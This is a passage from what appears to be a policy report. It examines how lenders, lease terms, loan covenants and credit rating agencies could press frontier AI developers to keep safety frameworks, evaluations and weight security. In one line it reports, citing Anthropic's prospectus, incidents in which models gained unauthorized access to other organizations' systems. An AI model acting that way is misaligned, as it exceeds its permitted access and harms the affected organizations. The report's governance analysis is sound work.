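A breach of the clause should not affect the rent either. Clifford Chance recommends putting promises about service quality in a separate operating agreement, so that a problem such as a power failure does not reduce the rent that repays the debt. Hut 8 and Fluidstack planned to sign such an agreement for River Bend, with a further guarantee from Google. Safety duties could also go in this kind of agreement. A missed safety report would then give the lenders whatever remedies the loan contract provided, without cutting off the rent that repays them.

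### Problems the check would face

Lenders have worked hard to make rent payable whatever happens. This weakens their interest in the tenant's conduct, but it also means they lose nothing when a developer delays a dangerous model. At River Bend, Fluidstack would owe about $1 million a day in rent in the first year whether or not Anthropic released anything. A lender could therefore ask for a framework that sets conditions for halting a release. The developer would bear the cost of the delay, although it could use the computers for other work in the meantime.

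Hyperscalers have often been able to dictate lease terms, but lenders have recently changed some of them. Peter Bergan, a property lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, told Facilities Dive that hyperscalers could once leave a lease by paying part of the rent, but that this right is starting to disappear because lenders won't finance buildings whose leases include it. Tenants also have few alternatives, since only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant in mid-2026.

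This is good evidence that lenders can change a lease, but almost every lender wants protection against early termination. A single bank that insisted on a safety clause could easily lose the deal. Blue Owl's talks about funding the Michigan campus stalled amid concerns that included tougher lease and debt terms, according to Capital Brief's summary of a Financial Times report, but Oracle said the project's developer had chosen the best partner from a competitive group. Either way, the project got funding elsewhere, including about $2 billion of equity from Blackstone funds.

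A developer can train a model in one building and run it in another, so a check limited to one site would let it move its riskiest work to a data center whose lenders don't check. The framework, evaluation and incident history should therefore cover the whole company. This would also be cheaper, because the developer could give the same yearly evaluation to the lenders behind every building it uses. Only the security statement would have to differ between sites.

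**Changes of tenant.** The Michigan notes run until 2045, and nobody knows which companies will be training frontier models by then. Oracle's unit needs the owner's written consent to transfer a lease to an unrelated company but can usually sublease space without it. A safety condition that covered only transfers would not apply to a company that subleased the space. KBRA already warns lenders that broader transfer rights can change their credit risk.

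Clifford Chance recommends that a new tenant meet a minimum credit rating or net worth. The lease could also require a safety framework and a recent outside evaluation, and apply the same test to subleases and large contracts for computing capacity. The test should cover any company that trains models with more than a stated amount of computing power, rather than naming OpenAI or Anthropic. The new US chip rule also uses a computing threshold to decide which data centers need a license.

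Developers often replace construction loans with bonds once a data center is running, and the bond buyers may never have spoken to the tenant. Safety duties in the lease and operating agreement would survive this change, unlike a private understanding between a bank and a developer. The bond terms would need to keep the adviser and make someone responsible for acting on its reports.

A planned sale can also make a bank more careful, because the bank has to satisfy the buyer. After the new US chip rule, DBS found it harder to complete a risk transfer of about $1 billion, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). If enough buyers asked about a tenant's safety practices, banks would have to collect the answers before lending.

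There may be few such buyers. The asset manager Pimco bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion of Michigan notes, and Meta also named it as a buyer of the Hyperion debt. If Pimco made a yearly safety evaluation a condition of buying the next large data-center bond, the project's owner would find it hard to replace Pimco's money.

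## Putting safety conditions into loan contracts

If a bond buyer such as Pimco required a yearly safety evaluation, the contract would have to state what happens when the evaluation is late or reveals a problem. Lenders' standard remedies include holding back money, raising the interest rate and demanding early repayment. But lenders designed these remedies to recover their own money, so most would need new wording to protect anyone else.

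An AI developer that takes out a loan makes the safety promises itself, but in a data-center loan the borrower is the project company, which would have to pass them on to its tenant through the lease.

### Six contract tools and their safety versions

The table starts with what lenders can require before they pay and ends with their right to demand all the money back.

| Tool | Safety version in plain words | Evidence that would trigger it |
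|---|---|---|
| Condition before payment | The lenders pay nothing until an evaluator they accept confirms that the developer ran every test its safety framework requires | No confirmation, or a report that a test is missing |
| Statement of fact | Nobody has stolen the developer's model weights in the past two years, and the developer has searched its systems for signs of theft | Access logs that reveal an earlier theft, or no record of a search |
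| Duty to report | The developer tells the lenders' adviser within five working days about any serious safety incident or any weakening of its framework | An incident record or a dated change to the framework, with no matching notice |
| Conduct covenant | The developer does not release a model that has reached a threshold in its framework until the required safeguards work | A release date earlier than the date on which the safeguards passed their tests |
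| Margin ratchet | The interest rate rises if the yearly evaluation finds a required test or safeguard missing, and falls again after the developer fixes it | The evaluator's report |
| Event of default | The lenders may demand full repayment if the developer knowingly breaks the release rule and does not withdraw the model within ten days | The evaluator's finding, plus internal messages showing that managers knew |

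The condition before payment is the easiest to enforce because lenders can withhold the money if the evaluator's confirmation is missing, without having to prove a breach in court. Lenders usually pay out a construction loan in installments, so they could repeat the condition for each one. But they can't use it after the last installment, which may come before the tenant has trained any models in the building.

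Borrowers often try to limit a statement of fact to what they know. That would badly weaken a statement about theft, because a developer that never looked for intruders can truthfully say it knows of none. The version in the table therefore also covers the developer's search for intruders.

If a loan contract requires the borrower to report serious incidents, the hard part is defining "serious." The contract could list the incidents that count, starting with events like those described in Anthropic's prospectus, in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

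A conduct covenant has to refer to a fixed set of rules, because otherwise a developer could comply by weakening its framework the day before a release. The contract could bind the developer to the version in force at signing, or to a later version only if it is stricter.

Lenders also need a way to act before they have proof. One pollution covenant, reproduced in *Do banks care about their borrowers' pollution?*, takes effect once any lender "has formed a reasonable belief" that material violations of environmental law may exist. The borrower must then carry out work such as cleanup or monitoring. An AI safety covenant could use the same test to decide when a developer must give an outside evaluator access to its records.

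### What lawyers advise lenders to AI companies

In *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026), the law firm Goulston & Storrs advises lenders to find out how AI produces the borrower's revenue, how the borrower trains and maintains its models, and how much it depends on other companies' data and infrastructure. The firm suggests having borrowers state that they obtained their data lawfully and know of no misuse of their models. Borrowers might also have to report regulators' inquiries, material model failures, significant data incidents and AI lawsuits.

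Goulston & Storrs also suggests a covenant to maintain reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk policies. This is the closest thing to a safety covenant in the published advice, but it is loose enough that a developer could argue its governance was reasonable even without conditions for halting a release. The firm does not expect AI clauses to become a uniform market standard soon.

*The lucrative AI debt market*, a March 2025 article by the law firm Sidley, concentrates on financial covenants, such as promises to keep debt below a certain multiple of profits. Sidley warns that a young AI company with irregular revenue could breach such a covenant often. It suggests measuring debt against recurring revenue instead, with a monthly check on cash, or declaring a default only if a breach lasts for two successive quarters. The borrower might then have to comply for two more quarters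 to remedy the breach.

Sidley suggests replacing some rigid ratios with performance measures, such as targets for product launches, but this could make a frontier developer less safe. A developer that held back a dangerous model could miss a launch target and breach its loan. Revenue targets have a similar effect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to them.

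Lenders could largely solve this by adding one sentence saying that a delay required by the developer's safety framework does not count as a missed target. They would give up a little protection and might want to limit the length of the delay. But this clause would be much easier to negotiate than a new safety duty, because the developer would want it too.

### Protecting the lender and protecting the public

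Under the reporting duty that Goulston & Storrs suggests, the developer in the earlier example of the stolen model and the attacked hospitals would have to tell its lenders about a significant data incident. The lenders would assess whether the developer could still repay them and, if so, could waive any breach. The hospitals might never hear about the notice, and they would have no right to enforce the contract.

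Lenders' response to pollution suggests that they would protect themselves first. Nguyen and Uzonwanne (2024) found that in the year after a borrower's environmental incident, lenders charged 18% higher interest rates. They were also 18 percentage points more likely to impose net worth and financial covenants and 7 points more likely to demand extra collateral. But they were 11 points less likely to link the interest rate to sustainability targets, the only one of these measures that would have rewarded the borrower for behaving better.

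The pollution covenant quoted earlier applies to hazardous materials on a site only if the likely liability exceeds a stated amount. A similar clause for AI might not cover the attack on the hospitals, since the developer may never have to pay for it. To protect the public, a covenant should apply when a developer breaks its framework or its model causes serious harm, whatever the cost to the developer. It should also require the developer to send incident reports to a regulator and the lenders at the same time, so that the lenders could not keep an incident private by granting a waiver.

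### What a margin ratchet would cost

Loan interest is usually a market rate plus a margin, and a ratchet changes the margin. In practice the changes are small. In 2022, the total adjustment in European loans to riskier companies was mostly 7.5 to 10 basis points, according to Reorg (2023), a credit research provider.

Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) described a $38 billion package. It had $23.25 billion for a site in Texas and $14.75 billion for one in Wisconsin, and Oracle was expected to use both sites to power OpenAI, according to The Edge Singapore. A ratchet of 5 basis points on the full amount would cost $38 billion × 0.0005, or $19 million a year.

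Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to about $185 million a day, so $19 million is roughly two and a half hours of revenue. The 90-day delay considered earlier would cost $3.4 billion.

The ratchet that would match this loss is

*r* = *C* ÷ (*L* × *T*)

where *C* is the cost of the delay, *L* the size of the loan and *T* the number of years for which the higher rate applies. The table ignores the fact that later payments are worth less than earlier ones.

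| Revenue lost through the delay | Matching ratchet, one year | Matching ratchet, five years |
|---|---|---|
| $340 million (2% of a quarter's revenue) | 89 basis points | 18 basis points |
| $1.7 billion (10%) | 447 basis points | 89 basis points |
| $3.4 billion (20%) | 895 basis points | 179 basis points |

These figures are probably too high in one respect, because a developer that delays a model also saves some running costs and may make some of the sales later. But they assume that the evaluator catches every breach. If it caught half of them, the ratchet would have to be twice as large.

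A fixed ratchet can also become too small as revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and more than that in the third quarter alone. A ratchet based on the average quarter in that first half would have been less than half the necessary size by September. A penalty set as a share of the developer's revenue would keep up better.

A large increase in the interest rate is commercially possible. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, but that notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. The same four-point increase on the Oracle-linked package would add $1.52 billion a year in interest, 80 times as much as 5 basis points would. After a little over two years, the extra interest would match a $3.4 billion loss.

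The extra interest would still fall on the borrower, which in the Oracle-linked loans is on the landlord's side of the deal, while OpenAI would decide whether to release a model. Unless the contracts passed the charge on to OpenAI, it would give OpenAI no reason to meet the safety conditions. Lenders would also earn more when a developer behaved badly, which would weaken their incentive to insist on improvement. They could avoid this by paying the extra interest into a fund for outside safety testing.

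### Whether loan terms change conduct

Banks have tried ratchets on a large scale in sustainability-linked loans. The borrower can spend the money on anything, but its interest rate depends on whether it meets environmental or social targets. Most studies find that these loans do little to change how borrowers behave.

*ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,831 such loans, worth $989 billion, from 2016 to 2021. It compared changes in borrowers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores with changes at similar companies that had ordinary loans. Borrowers started with better scores but did not improve afterwards. About 37% of the loans had no public information on measurable targets or how those targets affected the interest rate, and the scores of companies with these loans fell significantly.

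In one contract studied, a one-step change in the sustainability rating of Crown Holdings, a packaging company, changed its interest rate by 2.5 basis points. Under a different loan, a one-notch credit downgrade would have cost the computer maker HP 12.5 basis points. Borrowers paid up to 18 basis points more in total for a sustainability-linked loan than for a comparable one, mostly in fees. Kim and colleagues infer that some companies were paying for the sustainability label.

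*Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* (Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, 2023) graded the targets in loans to European Union and US borrowers from 2017 to 2022 and found an average score of 3.47 out of 6. Only 15% of the loans had a clear benchmark for judging how ambitious the targets were, and only half required independent verification at least once a year. Forty percent explicitly included a penalty for missing a target, and 17% offered only a reward for meeting it. The borrowers' ESG performance did not change significantly.

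*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) found that borrowers with these loans defaulted less often, but mostly because banks had chosen safer companies in the first place. A bank offering a safety-linked loan might likewise choose a developer that already tested its models carefully, then take credit for the testing.

Du and colleagues cite more favorable work by Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova, who found better ESG scores after sustainable borrowing in Europe. But a score can rise because a company publishes more about itself, so emissions are a better test. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) followed borrowers' emissions for up to three years and found no significant effect from 196 sustainability-linked loans, even those with clear, measurable targets.

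Green loans, which borrowers must spend on environmental projects, did much better in the same study. Borrowers made large cuts in emissions in the second and third years after the loan. The study included only 30 of these loans, and companies that take them may already have planned to cut emissions, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, a lender could apply the same approach to AI by funding a specific safety project, such as stronger protection for model weights, and paying only as the developer completed each part.

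A borrower can choose a sustainability target it would have reached anyway. *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), published by the Loan Market Association, a trade body, says that targets should go beyond what the law requires and not fall below the borrower's past performance without a plausible explanation. Borrowers must also report every year and have an independent party verify any result that could change the interest rate.

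By that standard, publishing a safety framework would be too easy a target for most leading developers, which already have one. A target of zero reported incidents would be worse, since staff could meet it by reporting less. For a company where earlier evaluations had found gaps, a better target would be for an outside evaluator to find every required test and safeguard in place. Auzepy and colleagues found that loans with more targets tended to have weaker ones, so a lender should choose two or three demanding targets.

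Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), thinks banks have improved since 2023. Its report *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025) describes more relevant targets, and banks turning away clients whose proposals were too weak. But it still calls the loans' rewards and penalties "de minimis", or too small to matter. Some borrowers worried about the scrutiny that follows a missed target, so a published failure may be a stronger incentive than the interest rate.

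Imposing duties directly on borrowers has a better record, at least where the state also enforces the law. Jiang and three colleagues found environmental covenants in 42% of the loans they sampled. About half of the contracts with these covenants only required the borrower to disclose information, while 13% combined disclosure with duties to act and to hire an auditor. Borrowers with environmental covenants cut their toxic releases more in states with frequent inspections and enforcement, and the cuts there were larger when the covenants combined disclosure with audits or action.

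Lenders learn of a breach from regulators' findings, and fines give them a financial reason to respond. A covenant on AI safety would probably also work best as an addition to an enforced law. If no regulator inspects a developer's tests or fines it for skipping them, lenders have less information about breaches and less money at risk from them.

Ordinary covenants can also harm safety. *Tough Love* (Spyridopoulos, 2017) found that stricter loan covenants raised profits and reduced operating costs, but only at poorly governed companies. This is good evidence that lenders can change how managers behave. However, safety testing is an operating cost, and a developer under pressure from a financial covenant might cut it. A lender that tightens financial covenants should therefore add one that protects the safety budget.

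### Why lenders rarely demand repayment

An event of default usually lets lenders demand immediate repayment of the whole loan or seize the collateral. Borrowers fear this more than any interest-rate ratchet, but lenders seldom want to do either while the borrower is still making payments.

If the lenders on the Oracle-linked package forced a sale that recovered 80% of the debt, they would lose $7.6 billion. That is as much as a 5-basis-point ratchet would bring in over 400 years. A half-built data center might fetch even less. Frank Benhamou of Cheyne Capital, quoted in The Decoder, pointed out that only a handful of operators are involved in these deals, so lenders might also struggle to find a replacement.

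Loans to AI developers raise a separate problem with collateral. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) describes AI companies' most valuable assets, including training data and model weights, as "intangible, illiquid, and legally radioactive". A lender that seized the weights and sold them to the highest bidder might also transfer a dangerous model to a company with weaker security. Any loan secured on frontier model weights should allow their sale only to buyers that can protect them at least as well as the developer did, and require the lender to delete them if it finds no such buyer.

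Lenders can use milder remedies, such as refusing the next installment, ordering an audit at the borrower's expense, or setting a deadline for fixing the problem. A grace period of a few weeks is reasonable for a late report but much too long for a dangerous model already in use. No deadline helps if the developer has published the weights, because people will have copied them.

Blocking payments to the owners is probably the most useful remedy in a data-center loan. Project lenders commonly control the account that receives the rent, and the contract can let them hold any surplus there until the borrower fixes a breach. At the Michigan campus, the 14% margin that KBRA expects would leave a surplus of about $147 million a year, counting only interest payments. By comparison, a 5-basis-point interest-rate ratchet on the $14 billion of notes would cost the borrower $7 million a year.

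The lenders would still receive their interest and the computers would stay on. The owners would get the money back once the breach ended, so they would lose less than $147 million, but they would still have a strong reason to press the tenant. The lease would have to give them the right to do so.

Banks can also remove the label from a sustainability-linked loan that no longer meets their standards. The FCA has seen this happen, though infrequently. Removing the label from a safety-linked loan might embarrass a developer that had advertised the loan, without reducing the value of the collateral.

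### The search for a safety covenant in AI financing

No published AI financing is known to contain a covenant on capability tests, safeguards against misuse, protection of model weights or conditions for halting a release. The best public source is the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, which include a credit agreement, a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo, a journalist, describes interest rates, revenue targets and chip delivery milestones, but no safety covenant. That account is not a legal review, and only a clause-by-clause reading of the credit agreement could rule out such a covenant.

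Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements. SEC rules allow this only for information that is not material and that the company treats as private or confidential. Anthropic could therefore have redacted a safety covenant there only if it considered the covenant immaterial to investors.

Other borrowers' contracts contain AI clauses. LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025) announced a database of these clauses from publicly filed agreements. The announcement describes clauses on AI's effect on the borrower's business and general AI covenants, but does not mention frontier safety. Most data-center loan contracts are private, so one could include a safety covenant without outsiders knowing.

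Private credit funds, however, have been dropping standard loan covenants to win deals, according to Financial Planning's *Private credit drops safeguard to win deals on Wall Street terms*. Ben Davis, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, expected more funds to accept looser covenants, or none, in 2026.

A lender that wanted a safety covenant would also have to pay lawyers to draft it from scratch. Climate campaigners dealt with this problem by publishing free model clauses. The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability linked loans*, for example, contains a clause that adds sustainability targets to an ordinary loan agreement. The project no longer maintains that clause, which still refers to industry principles from 2020. Model clauses on AI safety would go out of date much faster, so their publisher would need money to keep revising them.

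## How credit rating agencies treat AI governance

A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders and bond buyers set interest rates partly on the basis of these ratings, so a lender can charge for risk without drafting a new covenant. If agencies gave lower ratings to AI companies with poor safety practices, those companies would pay more to borrow, even from lenders who had never read a safety framework. The agencies' methods would allow this, but there is no public sign that any agency has done it.

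The three largest agencies are Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch Ratings. *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) lists the grades AAA, AA, A and BBB as investment grade and everything from BB down to D as speculative grade, often called junk. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three notches, so BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating and BB+ the highest junk rating. Moody's writes the three BBB notches as Baa1, Baa2 and Baa3.

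### Governance in a company's rating

Analysts at S&P judge how risky a company's business is, based on its industry, its competitors and the countries where it operates, and how large its debts are compared with its cash flow. They use these judgments to set a provisional rating, then adjust it for other factors, including liquidity, financial policy, and management and governance. Weak governance can therefore lower the rating of a company with sound finances, though the adjustment is often zero.

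Fitch scores eight factors and states how important each one is. When it upgraded Elior, a French catering group, to BB in February 2026, it gave higher importance to competitive position, profitability and financial structure, and lower importance to management and sector characteristics (Fitch Ratings, *Fitch Upgrades Elior Group S.A*, 2026). If Fitch weighted a frontier AI developer in the same way, a fall in its management score would affect the rating less than an equal fall in its profitability score.

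Agencies have also published separate scores for environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Moody's scores each of the three from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, according to the investment consultant Callan. It also gives a "credit impact score" that shows how much these risks affected the rating. Moody's describes this score as an output of the rating process, so it does not determine the rating. Moody's found that 20% of an early group of 1,709 borrowers would have had different ratings without ESG considerations.

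Fitch grades 14 ESG issues from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 means the issue had a material effect, positive or negative, on the credit rating, according to ESG Post's *Fitch Ratings releases global update on ESG relevance scores in structured finance*. Fitch was still publishing these scores in 2025.

S&P introduced a similar scale in 2021 but dropped it in August 2023 after investors objected (Brussels Signal, *S&P drops ESG scores from debt ratings after investor confusion*, 2023). It now describes these risks only in words, although Callan notes that it did not change how it weighs them. In The Star's *S&P decision to remove ESG scores splits market* (2023), Richard Hunter, Fitch's chief credit officer, defended numerical scores because they identify the companies whose ratings changed due to such risks. He has a point, because if an agency ever downgraded a developer over its safety practices, a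 number would make the case much easier to find.

Moody's governance score covers financial strategy, managers' track record, company structure, reporting and the board. A developer could do well on all of these without any conditions for halting a release. Product safety and data protection come under the social score, which might be a better fit for misuse safeguards and the protection of model weights. None of the three agencies appears to publish a score for AI safety practices.

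### Governance in a data-center rating

The borrower behind a data-center bond is a project company that may own one campus and employ nobody, so its managers matter little. Analysts ask whether the builder will finish on time, whether the tenant will pay, and how far the company's yearly income exceeds its debt payments. Governance mostly means legal limits on the owners, such as a ban on other business, a cap on new debt, and lenders' control of the account that receives the rent.

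The tenant's governance affects the debt's rating indirectly, through the tenant's own rating. S&P's rating of the Hyperion debt, for example, rests partly on Meta's guarantee. The $14 billion of notes for the Michigan campus are explicitly linked to Oracle's rating, according to Reuters (Ranganathan, 2026). A downgrade of Oracle could therefore hurt the notes even if nothing had gone wrong at the campus. OpenAI's conduct would matter to the notes' rating mainly through its effect on Oracle.

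### What the agencies write about AI

Most of the agencies' published work on AI in 2025 and 2026 is about spending and debt. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will all spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P also finds their credit harder to analyze because they increasingly use joint ventures, separate project companies and guarantees. In August, KBRA (2026) reported on similar off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies.

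These forecasts change quickly. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the five largest cloud providers to reach $1 trillion of capital spending by 2029, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). The newer forecast adds SpaceX, but that probably explains only part of the increase. Koharki quotes S&P as saying it is routinely "playing catch up" with Oracle's spending plans. If an agency struggles to predict next year's spending, which companies announce, it will find safety failures even harder to predict.

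The agencies also worry about technology and tenants. Moody's warned that data centers last 15 years or more, while the pace of innovation and adoption is hard to predict, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Moody's AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*. S&P's Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that Oracle leases data centers for 15 to 19 years but signs customers for at most five, a mismatch he called an "absolutely key risk".

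S&P's August announcement lists four main concerns: whether AI will earn enough, whether demand will last, whether companies are building too much, and how to treat commitments that resemble debt. It does not include regulation, lawsuits or cyberattacks. Analysts can still consider those risks when they rate a particular company, and theft of model weights would fit under cyber risk. But the announcement gives an AI developer's finance chief little reason to expect questions about weight theft before one occurs.

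### Recent rating actions

The table gives the reasons reported for three decisions.

| Company | Decision | Reported reasons or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | S&P cut it from BBB to BBB- in July 2026 | Heavy spending, negative cash flow, debt and leases, uncertain profits, competition and dependence on OpenAI |
| SpaceX | First ratings in June 2026: Moody's Baa1, Fitch BBB+, S&P BBB | Strong satellite and launch businesses and expected AI growth; Moody's also cited one person's control as a risk |
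| Anthropic | KBRA gave it BB+ in June 2026 | Selected figures on revenue and adjusted operating income, and a revenue forecast |

PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* reports that S&P admitted it had underestimated the cost of Oracle's AI business. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year to May 2027 from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion. It also counted $260 billion of leases that had not yet started. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue.

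None of these reasons concerns safety conduct at Oracle or OpenAI. But S&P also said that OpenAI's ability to pay depends on raising outside money and keeping its models market leaders. A serious safety failure could make both harder. S&P already tracks OpenAI's commitments to data-center operators and chipmakers as a rough guide to the company's prospects. It could track OpenAI's safety incidents for the same financial reason.

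Moody's saw SpaceX's concentrated voting power as a governance weakness because it limited independent oversight by the board and left the company heavily reliant on Elon Musk (Euronews, 2026). It still rated SpaceX three notches above junk. The same weakness could affect safety, since a board that can't overrule its chief executive can't stop a release, but Moody's is not reported to have made that connection.

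KBRA rated Anthropic before a $35 billion chip financing. The rating applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt that depended on Anthropic's own credit, while Broadcom guaranteed the rest. KBRA did not receive figures for free cash flow or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). It estimated what it could and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). All the inputs in that account are financial. KBRA may also have asked about safety, but the rating stayed private until the Financial Times obtained the documents.

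None of the three largest agencies has published a rating of Anthropic or OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported that by late November fund managers expected Anthropic to get a BB rating, and also pointed to the company's very large spending commitments.

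### How a safety failure could lead to a downgrade

Suppose again that thieves steal a developer's model and use it to attack hospitals. Fines and damages would use up the developer's cash or force it to borrow. A regulator might order it to withdraw the model, which would reduce its revenue. Customers might leave even without an order. If the developer could no longer pay for its computing capacity, its cloud provider would also lose money, and perhaps so would the lenders that financed the data center.

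A developer can also lose customers by keeping strict safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in February 2026 President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Claude, and the defense secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was about limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models. To a rating agency analyst, the lost revenue looks the same whether a customer leaves because a model is unsafe or because its developer refuses to loosen a safeguard.

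How much revenue a company can lose before a downgrade depends on its debts. S&P may downgrade Oracle again if its debt stays above 4.5 times EBITDA, and Chang expects the ratio to peak at 4.4. At that peak, a 2.2% fall in EBITDA (1 − 4.4 ÷ 4.5) would bring the ratio to 4.5 if debt stayed the same. If a safety scandal caused OpenAI to miss even a small part of its payments to Oracle for long, Oracle's rating could fall to junk.

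Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have debt-to-EBITDA ratios below 1. Their EBITDA would have to fall by about 78% for the ratio to reach 4.5, although agencies would downgrade companies with such high ratings well before that. A fine that would cause a crisis at a smaller developer might not lower one of these companies' ratings by even one notch.

### What happened after earlier failures

Regulators worldwide grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Moody's cut Boeing's rating from A2 to A3 that December, when the company announced it would stop building the plane. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Moody's cut the rating from Baa2 to Baa3 that April because it expected Boeing to generate too little cash.

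Equifax, a US credit bureau, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data on more than 140 million people. Moody's changed its outlook on the company from stable to negative in May 2019, after Equifax had recorded a $690 million charge for legal claims, but did not change the rating itself at that point. Moody's waited about as long as it took for the breach to affect the company's cash flow.

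Rating agencies acted faster on FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility at the center of a bribery case. Prosecutors brought charges in July 2020, and the company dismissed its chief executive in late October for violating its policies. Within days, S&P cut the company's rating two notches, from BBB to BB+, which is junk. S&P later gave FirstEnergy its second-worst governance score, according to The Deep Dive's *Goodbye ESG Scores*.

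The difference is probably that S&P could no longer trust the managers, and a rating relies heavily on what managers tell the agency. A developer might therefore be downgraded faster for lying about its safety tests than for openly running too few. That would give agencies a reason to compare a developer's framework with its conduct, even if they had no opinion on whether the framework was strict enough.

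### What one notch costs

A downgrade raises the interest rate on new debt and on loans whose rate depends on the rating, but usually not on existing fixed-rate bonds. The extra yearly cost is *D* × *s*, where *D* is the affected debt and *s* is the rise in the interest rate.

Credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default, offer one way to estimate *s*. Their yearly price, or spread, is a percentage of the insured debt. *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) As Junk* (Scott, 2026) reports that five-year swaps cost 3.77% for Oracle and 2.96% for SpaceX on November 25, 2026. In the ratings reported over the summer, all three agencies placed Oracle one notch below SpaceX. The table applies the gap between the two spreads, along with two other differences, to $10 billion of debt.

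| Comparison | Difference in rate | Extra cost per year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One notch under HP's loan contract | 0.125 percentage points | $12.5 million |
| Oracle compared with SpaceX | 0.81 points | $81 million |
| Anthropic's junior chip debt (about 8.5%) compared with the senior debt (5.75%) | 2.75 points | $275 million |

The Oracle figure is rough and probably too high for a typical notch. SpaceX has $93.5 billion of cash and Oracle only $36.4 billion, so traders would see a difference between them even if their ratings were equal. The last row combines the effects of holding a junior claim and of relying on Anthropic's credit rather than Broadcom's guarantee, which together amount to much more than one notch.

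A one-notch downgrade could still matter to a developer that borrowed heavily. If it raised the interest rate on $42 billion of ten-year debt by 0.81 percentage points, it would cost the developer about $3.4 billion over the life of the debt, as much as the 90-day release delay considered earlier. An interest-rate ratchet of 5 basis points on the same debt would cost $210 million over the same period.

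A downgrade from BBB- to BB+ can cost a borrower more than other one-notch downgrades because some life insurers and pension funds buy little or no junk debt. It can also affect other contracts, and Oracle has warned investors that a downgrade could change the terms of its data-center leases. The Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported that, a few weeks before S&P's decision, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-center operators.

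Traders reprice a company's debt without waiting for the agencies to change its rating. The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose by 73% in three months, to a level that implied a junk rating, while S&P still rated the company investment grade. If investors became seriously worried about an AI developer's safety practices, its borrowing costs could rise long before any downgrade.

### Why ratings may never reflect safety

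A credit rating measures only how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, so an agency could leave a rating unchanged after the attack on the hospitals and still have done its job.

Rare disasters also have little effect on a rating. Over the long run, about 0.6% of companies that S&P rates BB default in a given year. If better safety practices cut a developer's yearly chance of a ruinous accident from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, its chance of default would fall by 0.01 percentage points, too little to change a BB rating. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, the fair interest rate would fall by 0.6 basis points, or $600,000 a year on $10 billion of debt.

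The same reduction would look large for a company rated AA, since only about 0.02% of AA companies default in a year. But AA companies are the most likely to survive an accident. A catastrophe that damaged every borrower at once would hardly change how they rank against each other, and investors use ratings mostly for that ranking.

Agencies earn their fees from the companies they rate. In the last quarter of 2025, Moody's rated more than $70 billion of debt for companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to its *4Q25 Prepared Remarks*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. S&P and Moody's paid more than $2 billion in settlements with the US government and states, as four Republican state attorneys general noted in a letter to the agencies (Hilgers, Cox and colleagues, 2026). S&P's decision to downgrade Oracle,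 a very large borrower, suggests that fees don't always determine ratings. Koharki thinks the downgrade should have gone further, since S&P acknowledged that Oracle's current figures were not investment grade.

The attorneys general, by contrast, accused all three agencies of downgrading fossil-fuel companies on the basis of speculative climate predictions, against the agencies' own published methods. An agency that downgraded an AI developer because of a possible AI catastrophe could expect a similar letter. It could defend the downgrade more easily if it had first published how it assessed safety practices and then based its decision on facts it could check, such as a skipped test.

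Fitch's approach to climate risk offers a cautious model for assessing AI governance. In March 2026, Fitch introduced Climate Vulnerability Signals for certain public bodies outside the United States (Fitch Ratings, 2026). Analysts use the signals to identify borrowers that may be more exposed to climate risk and examine them more closely, but the signals don't feed directly into ratings. Analysts could use a similar signal for AI to identify developers with no outside evaluation of their safety practices, along with cloud providers and data centers that depend on those developers for much of their income. A developer could give an agency an unpublished safety evaluation, just as Anthropic gave KBRA an unpublished revenue forecast for its rating.

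## Whether financiers can judge frontier AI safety practices

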